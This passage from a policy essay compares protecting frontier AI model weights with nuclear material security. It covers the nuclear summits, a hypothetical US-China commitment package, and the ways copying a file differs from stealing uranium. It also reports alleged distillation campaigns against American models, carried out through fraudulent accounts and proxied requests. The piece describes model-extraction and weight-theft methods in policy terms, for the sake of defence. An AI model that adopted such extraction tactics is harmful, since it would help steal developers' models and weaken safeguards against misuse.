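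To prepare for the end of the summits, participants wrote action plans for five existing bodies, including the IAEA and Interpol. Tobey puts the number of commitments in these plans at 137. About forty states also formed a Nuclear Security Contact Group so that the sherpas, the officials who had prepared the summits and done most of the negotiating, would keep meeting.

In an essay for the 2018 study, Laura Holgate, who had been the American sherpa, wrote that momentum had "certainly slowed" and that working-level officials often seemed to have forgotten what their leaders had promised. American efforts to make pledges a habit at the IAEA's ministerial meetings had largely failed. She also pointed out that many achievements were permanent, such as countries giving up their uranium.

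Weight protection has few lasting achievements, because developers train new models every few months and must protect each one from the first day. Commitments on weights would therefore depend more on continued attention than commitments on uranium did.

### The AI summits and model weights

Governments already hold a series of AI summits. The first took place at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Before the summit, the British government asked leading companies to publish their safety policies, including how they secured model weights. But the declaration did not commit any government to protecting model weights.

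The AI summit in Seoul in May 2024 produced the only promise on weights in that summit series so far, and it came from companies, not governments. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Among other things, they agreed to invest in cybersecurity and insider-threat safeguards to protect unreleased weights. The signatories included both American companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer.

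The ministers' statement from the AI summit in Seoul warned that frontier models might help non-state actors acquire chemical or biological weapons. This warning was the closest the AI summits came to naming a shared threat from such actors, but China's government did not sign the statement.

The series then moved on to other subjects. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI. In New Delhi in February 2026, more than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration. The companies made new commitments there to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages, but none concerning theft.

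Nobody has formally checked whether the companies kept their promise from Seoul. They had also agreed that before the Paris summit they would publish frameworks for managing severe risks, and METR, an American group that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with such a framework in 2025. Most of these frameworks discuss protecting weights, but publishing a plan does not show that a company has carried it out.

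Some outsiders have at least examined an identical promise that American companies made to the White House in 2023. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang et al., 2025) scored 16 companies on what they had disclosed. The average for weight security was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company with excellent security could still score zero if it had published nothing that earned a point. States' progress reports had the same problem, though states disclosed considerably more than the companies did.

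The nuclear summits had one subject, and each leader knew that the same people would ask about it again in two years. The AI summits changed their theme with each host, and nobody in Paris or New Delhi had to account for the promises made in Seoul to secure model weights.

### An invented gift basket for weights

Rohlfing, who leads the Nuclear Threat Initiative, argues in *Nuclear Security Summits* that gift baskets could work in other fields, such as climate change and arms control. She also reports the main criticism of them, that a few diligent countries cannot make up for a careless one when a single theft is enough. She answers that baskets need to rest on common rules. A basket for model weights signed by both the United States and China would cover most of the companies worth stealing them from, so the criticism would have less force than it had for uranium, which was spread across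 dozens of countries.

The basket below is an invented example. It covers only models with dangerous abilities that the signatories have agreed to list. The assumed attacker is a criminal group or disloyal employee in RAND's OC3 category.

| Commitment | Evidence that a signatory has kept it | What the evidence would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Make SL3 protection a legal duty for developers of listed models, and name an authority to enforce it | The text of the law, the authority's staff and budget, and the number of developers it supervises | Whether the authority enforces the law |
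| Require each developer to hire outside testers every year to attempt a theft with an OC3 group's resources | A signed statement from the testers with the dates, the methods allowed and whether they reached the weights, then a second one after repairs | Whether the developer chose lenient testers |
| Have each developer list every complete copy of the weights and delete those it does not need | Totals before and after, which the authority has compared with storage and transfer records | Any copy that somebody made without leaving a record |
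| Hold one joint exercise on a simulated theft before the next summit | The date, the participants and a short joint account of what went wrong | How good anyone's defences are |
| Tell the other signatories within three days of confirming a theft by a non-state actor | Test messages that the others have received and answered, and a dated notice for any real theft | A theft that the developer never noticed or the government hid |

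The first and fourth commitments are the easiest to prove, but they are the weakest evidence of whether a thief could get in. They would still make good house gifts for a first summit, because a government could complete them on time and a rival could see that it had. The second is the most useful. As with the uranium shipments, someone other than the government making the promise sees the result, provided the other signatories have some say in who the testers are.

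The fifth commitment is the hardest to judge because two years without a report could mean either that there were no thefts or that nobody reported them. The signatories could not tell which until a stolen model turned up somewhere. The test messages would show only that the channel worked.

The two-year summit cycle would also need adjusting, because a model at the frontier during one summit might be ordinary by the next. Officials would have to update the list of covered models between summits, which would give the sherpas a reason to keep meeting.

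## How model weights differ from fissile material

Most of the measures that states agreed on at the nuclear summits depend on physical facts about uranium and plutonium. Both are heavy metals that give off radiation, and losing some reduces the owner's stock. None of this is true of a computer file. Measures that depend on these facts may not work for model weights, while those that depend on people, such as background checks on staff, may transfer almost unchanged.

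### Theft that leaves the original in place

Operators of nuclear sites weigh their material, compare the total with their records and investigate any shortfall. At a plant that separates eight tonnes of plutonium a year, however, a 1% measurement error is 80 kg, and the IAEA estimates that 8 kg may be enough for a bomb. A patient insider could hide small thefts within that error, but there would still be a shortfall for an auditor to find.

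Weighing fissile material can reveal a theft, but copying model weights leaves the original file unchanged, so checking that file will not show that a copy was stolen. The closest equivalent to weighing is a record of who opened the file, which machines hold copies and how much data left the network. Auditors can rely on that record only if the thief could not edit it, so the logs need nearly as much protection as the weights.

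Criminal law has a similar problem. The Convention obliges its parties to make stealing nuclear material a crime, and in many legal systems stealing means depriving the owner of something. In Oxford v Moss, an English case from the late 1970s, a student obtained an exam paper in advance, intending to read it and return it. The judges decided that he had not stolen the information in it, because information was not property under the theft law. Trade-secret and hacking laws now cover many such cases, but two governments that promised to punish theft of weights would have to specify that unauthorised copying counts.

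A smuggler can sell a kilogram of uranium only once, but someone who steals model weights can sell a hundred copies and still keep one, so recovering a copy achieves very little.

### Kilograms and terabytes

The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material needed for one bomb, including losses during manufacturing. For highly enriched uranium (HEU), this is 25 kg of uranium-235. About 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90% contains that much and takes up roughly a litre and a half. At 20% enrichment, the lower limit for HEU, it would take 125 kg of uranium. The significant quantity of plutonium is 8 kg, which fills less than half a litre.

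A model with one trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights, takes up one terabyte at one byte per parameter. That is eight trillion bits, which a connection of one gigabit (a billion bits) per second can transfer in 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours. At 100 megabits per second, a speed many homes have, the transfer takes about 22 hours.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives the sizes of two models from the Chinese developer Zhipu, also called Z.AI. The rest of the table was calculated.

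| Model | Parameters | File at one byte each | Copying time at 1 gigabit/s | Copying time at 100 megabits/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.4, released November 2026 | 750 billion | 0.75 TB | 1.7 hours | 17 hours |
| Round-number example | 1 trillion | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | 22 hours |
| GLM-5.5, delayed | about 3 trillion | 3 TB | 6.7 hours | 67 hours |

Developers often use two bytes for each parameter, which doubles these times. A thief willing to accept somewhat worse answers could shrink the file to half a byte per parameter before sending it. An insider may not need the network, because a fingernail-sized memory card can hold a terabyte.

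Nuclear rules get stricter as the amount of material grows, which works because the danger grows with the mass. The Convention puts 5 kg of uranium-235 in HEU, or 2 kg of plutonium, in its most protected category. The size of a weights file is a much poorer guide to danger. Z.AI claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion parameters. If that is even roughly true, a limit set in terabytes would cover the wrong models, which is another reason to decide which models to cover by their abilities.

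File size helps the defender in one respect, because a developer who notices the copying halfway through and cuts the connection may lose almost nothing. Half of a weights file is probably worth very little, since each layer of the calculation feeds the next and the thief cannot replace the missing layers with parts of another model. A thief with half the uranium for a bomb, by contrast, might buy the rest from someone else.

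### Nothing for a detector to find

Plutonium emits neutrons that pass through lead, and border guards have detectors that pick them up. HEU is much harder to detect, as the smugglers in Georgia knew, but someone still has to move it in a car or bag, so customs officers have at least a chance of finding it.

Police have no comparable way to detect stolen weights. An encrypted copy looks like any other encrypted data, and it can cross a border without a courier. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, point out that reactors, fuel, centrifuges and scientists are relatively easy to notice when they move between countries, while little can stop a model from spreading after its developer releases it. They are mostly describing deals between governments, and a few kilograms of smuggled fissile material are far less conspicuous than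 a reactor. Even so, the police caught the Georgian couriers on the way to a buyer, and a weight thief doesn't need to travel to deliver a copy.

The radiation detectors that states built along roads and at ports are therefore no use for finding stolen weights. The developer has to detect the theft before the data leaves the building, because the next chance comes when the stolen model turns up in use.

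### How long a stolen copy stays dangerous

Plutonium-239, the plutonium isotope preferred for bombs, has a half-life of about 24,000 years, and uranium-235 has one of about 700 million years, so uranium stolen in 1993 would work just as well today.

A model's lead over its competitors lasts months. Moonshot, another Chinese developer, usually releases a major model every six months, according to The Business Times. Klyman and Piliero wrote in 2024 that many models just one generation behind the best were already free to download.

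A stolen model does not degrade, but newer models can make it less useful, depending on what the thief wants it for. A model that finds software flaws loses value as defenders use newer models to find and repair the same flaws. A model that can guide a novice through growing a pathogen remains about as dangerous as on the day of the theft, because nobody can patch the human body the way they patch software.

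A rule for plutonium can stay the same for decades, but a list of covered models needs regular updating. Officials would also have to remove older models, for instance when a published model can do the same things. Treaties are badly suited to this because they are slow to amend. The amendment to the Convention took almost eleven years to come into force. At its usual pace, Moonshot would make more than twenty releases in that time.

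### What the thief still has to do

A group that has stolen enough highly enriched uranium still has to build a bomb. The simplest design fires one piece of uranium into another, and American engineers trusted it enough to drop one on Hiroshima without a full test. This design does not work with plutonium, which needs explosives that squeeze the metal evenly from all sides. With either material, the group needs a design, people who can machine a toxic, flammable metal, and a workshop it can use undetected for weeks or months, all to produce one bomb.

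Someone who steals model weights mostly needs to rent computers to use them. The model has to fit in the memory of linked chips. A server with eight Nvidia B300s, each with 288 gigabytes, holds 2.3 terabytes, more than enough for the one-terabyte example. The Business Times reported a market price of $7.19 an hour for one B300 in late November 2026, so the server would cost about $58 an hour, or $1,400 a day. A criminal group with the $1 million that RAND assigns to its OC3 class could rent it for almost two years and use it for a different task every day.

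A group that stole model weights could not run a worldwide hacking campaign from one server, and a cloud company might cut off its access. But these obstacles are much lower than those facing a group that stole uranium. States could count on some thieves failing to turn fissile material into a weapon. With model weights, security depends more on preventing the theft itself.

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, treats chips as a better counterpart to uranium than model weights. Belfield accepts that a trained model is intangible but argues that training is a physical process that requires huge data centres, a great deal of electricity and chips that few companies can make. Many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three manufacturers, whereas each sensitive item on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the countries that coordinate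 nuclear export controls, has between 6 and 59.

This is a good argument for monitoring who trains frontier models, but it helps much less against theft, because a thief skips the training and needs only a handful of chips to run the model. The American rule of 19 November 2026, which requires licences before overseas data centres can provide large amounts of advanced computing to Chinese companies, does not apply to a gang that rents one server.

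### Distillation

A competitor can gain some of a model's abilities without obtaining its weights. One method is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another (Toner, 2026). The developer of the weaker model sends the stronger one thousands or millions of questions, discards the poor answers and trains its own model on the rest.

Chinese researchers have published accounts of distillation, in which they train their own models on the outputs of US ones. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. In a paper from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them with another OpenAI model, and built 10,750 training examples in two languages for one of Alibaba's Qwen models.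 They warned that relying too much on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

Distillation is not illegal, and American laboratories routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict its use in their terms of use when the result is a competing model. The 2026 dispute was about the scale of distillation and the use of disguise. On 12 February, OpenAI wrote to a committee of the House of Representatives that DeepSeek was trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, according to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*. On 23 February, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

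In April the White House accused China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026). On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency published a joint advisory saying that Chinese developers had been extracting abilities from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness" (AP, *China hits back at US claims of ‘malicious’ AI distillation*). The advisory named six companies and called distillation the core of their strategy, CyberScoop reported.

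Anthropic published its largest figures two days later. It now accused seven Chinese laboratories, and Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the details:

- Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to operators linked to Alibaba. They used over 3,500 accounts and attached a fixed instruction to every request, which made Claude write out its reasoning before it answered.
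- Moonshot had quietly passed on about 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude within ten days and shown them Claude's answers as if they came from Moonshot's model.
- Zhipu first went after the hacking abilities of Fable, Anthropic's most advanced model, and gave up when the defences proved too hard. It then turned to an older model.

China's commerce ministry rejected all the U.S. accusations. It called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, including on Chinese models, and threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). It also objected to security agencies intervening on behalf of private businesses, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI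 Distillation*. Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, had earlier said that the Americans were trying to "kick away the ladder" (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026).

The charge of a double standard has some merit. Computer Weekly notes that the American companies themselves face accusations of training on other people's data without permission. But defending distillation as a technique does not explain thousands of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's numbers come from its own logs, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

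It is unclear how much the Chinese companies gained from distillation. One American official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. A source told The Business Times that better safeguards against distillation partly caused GLM-5.5's delay, which suggests that Z.AI relied on distillation to some extent. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Moonshot denies its Kimi K3 model owed its gains to distillation. In the same article, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution explains that distilled data matters most for post-training, which later refines a model's skills, while the basic abilities come from large training runs on many chips.

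Distillation is a poor route for a terrorist group. It yields only some of the stronger model's skills, and the group would need a decent model of its own to start from. The group would also have to use the stronger model through the developer's service, under controls that a weight thief escapes.

The bigger danger to a joint arrangement is political. Read literally, a promise to protect models from "non-state actors" would cover Alibaba and DeepSeek, because they are companies. American politicians already hear distillation discussed alongside economic theft and espionage, as when Mahmood testified to a House committee in April about ways to steal American AI. At talks in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials said they were open to acting against distillation that amounted to intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

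The two governments could keep distillation off the agenda, as the American hosts did with Iran's programme in 2010, and define theft as unauthorised copying of the weights themselves. American companies would then have a real grievance about distillation and no remedy under the arrangement, but it would still cover the thieves both governments fear.

### Stolen know-how

Techniques can leak too. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer, accusing him of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios. Nuclear techniques have leaked in similar ways. In the 1970s, for example, Abdul Qadeer Khan copied centrifuge designs while working in the Netherlands and took them to Pakistan's weapons programme.

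Nuclear know-how resembles model weights in that a thief can copy it without anyone noticing. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that the philosopher Toby Ord concluded from Soviet spying on the American bomb project that key ideas in AI would leak even under security as tight as at Los Alamos. But a centrifuge design is useless without a factory, so it mainly tempts states, as stolen training methods do. The Convention covers material and facilities and leaves know-how to secrecy laws and export controls. An arrangement for weights could sensibly leave AI know-how to those laws and controls too.

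### Private owners and servers abroad

Governments own most weapons-usable nuclear material or closely license the few operators that hold it, so a president who promised at a summit to ship uranium away could usually order the shipment. Frontier models, by contrast, belong to companies. Klyman and Piliero cite a count in which companies built 51 notable models in 2023 and governments built two. A leader who promised SL3 for every frontier model in the country would be making that promise on behalf of competing companies, and Belfield wrote in September 2024 that none of them had reached that level.

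Weights may also be held abroad. The amended Convention makes each state responsible for protecting the material on its own territory, which is a clear rule for material in a vault. Moonshot and Alibaba depend heavily on overseas data centres, according to an analyst quoted by Lin. The Business Times cites a New York Times report that a firm called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. A company that trains or runs a model in an overseas data centre has to keep the weights there, at least temporarily. The server, its operator and the owner of the weights could then fall under three different governments, and someone has to decide which government is responsible for protecting the weights.

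### The missing line between civil and military

Klyman and Piliero argue that nuclear controls benefit from a sharp distinction between civilian and weapons activities. A power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium, so a country can have nuclear electricity without the dangerous steps of producing them. Many agreements rely on this. They overstate the distinction when they say those steps have no peaceful purpose, since some research reactors still burn highly enriched uranium and France separates plutonium to make reactor fuel. But inspectors can measure how enriched a sample is, which helps show what it can be used for.

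Nobody can separate the civilian uses of a weights file from the military ones. A model that helps a chemist design a drug might also help a terrorist with a nerve agent. *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*, in Tom's Hardware, describes military cases from Anthropic's September report. One user in China had Claude draft the specification for an anti-torpedo system, which Anthropic believes was meant for the Chinese navy. Another used it to write about 16 software modules for attacking air defences, with a default scenario that at one point listed 12 targets in Taiwan. Both used a commercial model that anyone might also use for ordinary tasks such as writing a cover letter.

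The Convention's main protection duties cover only civilian material, and each state decides which of its material is military. A military exemption for model weights would have to depend on who holds a copy and why. Otherwise, a ministry could exempt any company's model by signing a contract to use it.

### Critics of the nuclear comparison

Scholars have argued about nuclear analogies for AI for a decade. Hatz, at Uppsala University, reviewed 43 works that use them. Their authors accept broad similarities between the two technologies: both came from scientific breakthroughs, have peaceful and harmful uses, matter strategically and could do harm on a global scale. Klyman and Piliero add that both need scarce physical inputs, and that the United States and China control more than two thirds of the world's advanced computing power, which gives the two countries considerable influence.

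Hatz lists more differences, noting that software is intangible, AI develops much faster than governments can respond, private industry leads its development, compliance is hard to verify, and there is no agreement on the danger like the one that followed Hiroshima. Klyman and Piliero conclude that governments should stop trying to contain the technology and instead agree on how to behave. They point to the 2015 pledge by Barack Obama and Xi Jinping that neither country would steal intellectual property through hacking, though American officials later accused China of breaking it.

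Belfield defends an AI agency modeled on the IAEA. He argues that tests of frontier models can supply the missing agreement on risk, and that the IAEA is a success by most assessments. Hatz argues that the comparison is useful even where it fails, because we learn something from finding out that a nuclear policy would not work for AI.

Much of this debate concerns goals broader than protecting weights, such as deciding who may build powerful AI or inspecting what they build. Hatz sorts the literature under four headings, and none of them is theft by non-state actors. If both governments only want to keep gangs out of their companies' servers, the objections that there is no consensus on extinction risk and that AI is useful for everything else hardly matter. The objection that software is intangible matters more, because the thing to protect is a file.

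In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviews, conclude that rivals will not consider an arrangement fair if it locks in one country's lead. Beijing could object in the same way to Bessent's remark in May about rolling out American rules to the world.

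### Which nuclear measures still work

The table sorts the main nuclear security measures by how well they would suit model weights. The sorting is an inference from the differences above, not a published scheme.

| Nuclear measure | For model weights | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Background checks, and two people present for sensitive work | Carries over | A bribed or angry employee is the same problem for both kinds of owner |
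| Design basis threat | Carries over | RAND's OC3 class already describes the likely thieves by their people, time and money |
| Weighing material and comparing it with the books | Needs changing | Copying leaves no shortfall, so auditors have to check access records, copies and outgoing data |
| Stricter protection above a set number of kilograms | Needs changing | A smaller model can be the more dangerous one, so the threshold has to be an ability |
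| Laws against theft | Needs changing | They have to cover copying that leaves the owner's file untouched |
| Each state protects what is on its territory | Needs changing | The owner, the server and its operator may be in different countries |
| Rules for civilian material only | Needs changing | One file can serve both uses, so the exemption has to depend on the holder |
| Reducing stocks | Needs changing | Deleting spare copies helps, but the work starts again with every new model |
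| Radiation detectors at borders | Fails | Weights give off nothing and need no courier |
| Recovering what was stolen | Fails | The thief may have kept or sold other copies |
| Keeping a capability from others by guarding the store | Fails in part | Distillation extracts some abilities through ordinary accounts |

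## Military material and state adversaries

Before two governments agree to protect model weights, they must decide whose copies the agreement covers and which thieves it applies to. The 2005 amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material is narrow on both points. It excludes the material in states' weapons programmes and the actions of their armed forces.

### What the treaty leaves to its owners

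Under the *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (Canada Treaty Series, 2023), the Convention applies to nuclear material and facilities "used for peaceful purposes". It excludes material "used or retained for military purposes" and any facility containing such material. The word "retained" covers plutonium stored for possible use in new warheads. The exclusion of facilities goes further. On a plain reading, a plant that keeps civilian uranium in the same building as a military stock is entirely outside the treaty.

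The treaty mentions military material only in its preamble. There the parties recognise that each state is responsible for protecting the military material it has, and record their understanding that this material is and will continue to be "accorded stringent physical protection". A preamble helps lawyers interpret a treaty but creates no duties of its own, so no party can require another to show that this is true.

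Most of the world's weapons-usable material falls under the exclusion. IPFM's *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (2026), from a panel of independent researchers, puts the total at about 1,810 tonnes at the start of 2025. About 1,100 tonnes of HEU and 140 tonnes of plutonium, together 69% of the total, were in weapons or available for them. The share excluded from the treaty is somewhat higher, because fuel reserved for naval reactors is also military and the panel counts it separately. In 2016 the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) used a figure of 83%, but it counted everything outside civilian programmes, so the difference is not evidence of a decline.

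States can also change their minds about whether nuclear material is for military or civilian use. France has stated that it will use material from warheads it retired in the 1990s to make new ones as necessary. The United States, by contrast, offered surplus plutonium to industry in 2025.

### Why nuclear-armed states insisted

A state that accounts for its military material reveals something about its arsenal. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) bases its warhead estimates partly on how much fissile material each state has probably produced. The International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) estimates that China has about three tonnes of military plutonium, enough for 750 warheads at 4 kg each, a common assumption. Anyone who learned the true figure could work out the most warheads China could have. Details of how a store is guarded would also help someone attack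 it.

The Convention's duties would also have been awkward to apply to armed forces. Each state must license and inspect operators, and penalize those who fall short, through an authority independent of any body that promotes nuclear energy. Applied to warhead stores, these rules would have had civilian regulators inspecting military sites. They would also have given states without nuclear weapons, many of which wanted the nuclear-armed states to disarm, a treaty under which to ask questions about the arsenals.

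Nuclear-armed states have generally become less open about their arsenals, which SIPRI calls a worrisome trend. According to NTI's *What the data shows* (2026), only four of the 22 countries with weapons-usable material have published their stocks of highly enriched uranium every year for the past decade. France and Britain are the only nuclear-armed states of the four.

### Y-12 and the statement that several states refused

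In the early hours of 28 July 2012, three peace activists cut through the fences at Y-12, the complex in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, that houses the main American store of bomb-grade uranium. One of them, Megan Rice, was an 82-year-old nun. They painted slogans on the storage building, splashed it with human blood and were still there when a guard arrived. The US Energy Department's inspector general found that sensors had detected the intruders, but the guards were used to false alarms and responded slowly. A camera that should have shown the break-in had been out of order for months.

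The activists could not get into the building and did not want the uranium. But they had got past the outer defences of a military site owned by the United States, the richest and most experienced owner of such sites. Four months earlier, American officials had been in Seoul urging other countries to guard their uranium better. The Convention gave foreign governments no right to ask what had gone wrong. Other states learned the details because American investigators and members of Congress chose to publish them.

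As a first step on military material, NTI proposed a gift basket for the 2016 summit in which countries would repeat that such material needs protecting and describe what they were doing to protect their own. Countries could have signed without disclosing figures or locations or allowing visits. Several still refused, and the summit took no new steps on the subject. The communiqué's one sentence on military material reaffirmed that each state is responsible for the security of all its nuclear material, including material in weapons.

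A few states volunteered some information. The United States and Britain described measures they were taking to protect their military material, and Pakistan declared that it had secured its material and related facilities "in all places", which may have included military ones. The United States also published new figures for its HEU, which had fallen from about 741 tonnes in 1996 to 586 in 2013. Outsiders could not check any of this, but the disclosures showed that a government could discuss military security in general terms without obvious harm.

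The UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540 in 2004 to keep weapons of mass destruction from non-state actors. The resolution is binding and, as NTI pointed out, covers military stocks, so states must secure the material in their warheads too. States report to a UN committee on how they carry out the resolution, and NTI suggested that they use these reports to describe how they secure military material. The summit did not take up the idea.

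### What the rules do about armies

The Convention defines sabotage as any deliberate act against a nuclear facility or nuclear material that could endanger people through radiation. A missile strike would fit that definition, but Article 2 excludes the activities of armed forces during an armed conflict and leaves them to the law of war. Under another clause, nothing in the Convention authorises force against peaceful nuclear sites. The treaty therefore neither permits nor forbids an army to attack a reactor.

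The gap has mattered a good deal since 2022. Russian troops occupied the closed Chornobyl plant on the first day of their invasion of Ukraine and a week later captured Zaporizhzhia, Europe's largest nuclear power plant, which they still hold. On 25 November 2026, Zaporizhzhia lost its last working outside power line and switched to emergency diesel generators for the 28th time in the war, according to Report's *IAEA seeks local ceasefire after Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant loses external power* (2026). A drone had killed a welder there on 29 October, and another killed an employee in early November. The IAEA did not name the attacker in the November case, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Drone strike kills worker at Zaporizhzhia Nuclear Power Plant, IAEA says*. *Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards in Ukraine* (Kitsell, 2025), a British statement to the IAEA's board, describes a strike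 on a substation that cut power for three hours to the shelter over Chornobyl's destroyed reactor.

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and destroyed or badly damaged its enrichment plants, except one at Isfahan that no inspector has seen. By mid-November 2026 Iran had not let IAEA inspectors back into any of the bombed sites, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). American and Israeli forces hit nuclear sites again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين* (2026). When that war started, the IAEA (2026) focused on possible radiation emergencies, as its mandate required. In May a drone carrying a large explosive charge damaged an electrical installation at the Barakah power plant in the United Arab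 Emirates, and the plant needed diesel generators.

NTI counts 16 countries with confirmed battles or explosions within ten miles of their nuclear facilities between March 2025 and May 2026. The list includes Chile and Sweden, so it is not limited to countries at war.

The parties to the amended Convention held their first review conference from 28 March to 1 April 2022, while Russian soldiers were occupying the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant. Davenport (2022), in *States Review Nuclear Security Treaty*, reports that they judged the treaty adequate for current needs. That judgment is reasonable if the treaty is meant to protect reactors from thieves and saboteurs, but strange if it is meant to protect them from everyone, including foreign armies.

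The law of war fills only part of the gap. An additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions restricts attacks on nuclear power stations. By NTI's count, 41 of the 50 countries and areas with nuclear facilities or weapons-usable material have ratified it, but the United States and Israel have not. Russia seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station despite being a party. The protocol's special protection also does not cover enrichment plants.

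Attacks by states can also make ordinary theft easier. Iran reportedly moved about 400 kg of HEU before the June 2025 strikes. *Sustaining Nuclear Security in an Evolving World* (Neakrase, 2026) notes that such material is more vulnerable in transit, that the new location might lack the protections of the old one, and that people with access to it might take bribes. *IAEA chief says Iran hasn't disclosed information on nuclear material* (JNS, 2026) puts the stock at about 440 kg (972 pounds), enriched to as much as 60%. That is enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's rule of thumb, and the agency has been unable to track it for about 18 months.

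AI companies could face a similar problem. A developer that fears a rival state will sabotage its main data centre has good reason to keep backup copies of its weights elsewhere, but each backup is another copy that could be stolen. The deterrence half of *Superintelligence Strategy* requires governments to prepare to sabotage each other's AI projects, and the more seriously they do so, the more copies there will probably be to guard.

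### Military copies of a commercial model

Armed forces already use the models that companies sell to everyone else. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. A few months earlier, the Chinese state arms maker Norinco had unveiled a military vehicle that ran on DeepSeek's model. Neither government would sign an arrangement that let the other ask how its forces used AI, so some exclusion for military use seems unavoidable.

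Copying the Convention's clause would be a mistake, partly because a single defence contract could then exempt a whole model. The clause also excludes any facility containing military material, so a commercial data centre that hosted one copy for an air force would be exempt, along with everything else in it. A safer rule would exclude only the copies that a ministry or its contractors hold on separate government networks. The developer would still have to protect its other copies, whoever its customers were.

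The excluded copies would be just as dangerous if stolen, and governments do lose files. The US National Security Agency (NSA) kept a hacking tool called EternalBlue, which exploited a flaw in Windows. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017, and within weeks somebody had built it into WannaCry, a program that locked computers in some 150 countries and disrupted British hospitals. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea. Before the leak, the NSA could have told other governments that it guarded its tools stringently, much as the Convention's parties did about their warheads, and those governments could not have checked.

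Each government could at least promise to protect military copies of model weights no less strictly than it requires companies to protect theirs. The other side could not check that promise, but it would go further than what several nuclear-armed states were willing to sign in 2016. It would also give a defence ministry's security staff a commitment to cite when requesting funds.

### Which attackers the two governments could cover

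RAND's attacker classes range from hobbyists to the largest state operations. The assessments below are inferences from these classes and from experience with nuclear security, not a published proposal.

| Class | Could a US-China arrangement cover it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateurs | Yes, but it would add little | Companies have every reason to stop these attacks without a treaty |
| OC2, opportunistic professionals | Yes, as a minimum for the weakest companies | A careless developer in either country could still let one capable hacker in |
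| OC3, organised crime and insiders | Yes, and this should be its main purpose | Neither government employs these thieves, and both could suffer from what they sell |
| OC4, routine state operations | Only indirectly | Some third countries steal for money, but the two governments' own spies also work at this level |
| OC5, top-priority state operations | No | Each would be defending itself mainly against the other, and would want to keep its methods secret |

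The boundary between OC3 and OC4 is less clear in practice. The FBI blamed North Korea for the theft of about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025, so a government can steal for money as a gang does. A North Korean team might well try to steal a model and sell it. The United States and China would both have reason to worry about this. China is unlikely to sign a text that names North Korea, but a standard based on OC3 would cover a North Korean operation at that level without naming any country.

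Contractors make it harder still to tell state from non-state actors. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a private Chinese company, with hacking for China's security ministries and also on their own initiative, to sell what they found. China has repeatedly denied sponsoring hackers. If the accusation is right, the same employees could be state agents in one operation and non-state actors in another. A duty to guard weights still works in such a case, because the developer has to stop intruders whoever employs them, but a duty to prosecute thieves might not, because a government may protect people who also work for it.

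The arrangement should include as little as possible about spying. Copying the Convention's exemption for military forces would exempt some of each side's hackers and leave the status of others unclear, because the NSA belongs to the Defense Department while China's Ministry of State Security is a civilian body. Neither government would accept an article that seemed to make its intelligence officers criminals. Each would also have to accept that better security at the other's companies would make them harder for its own spies to break into.

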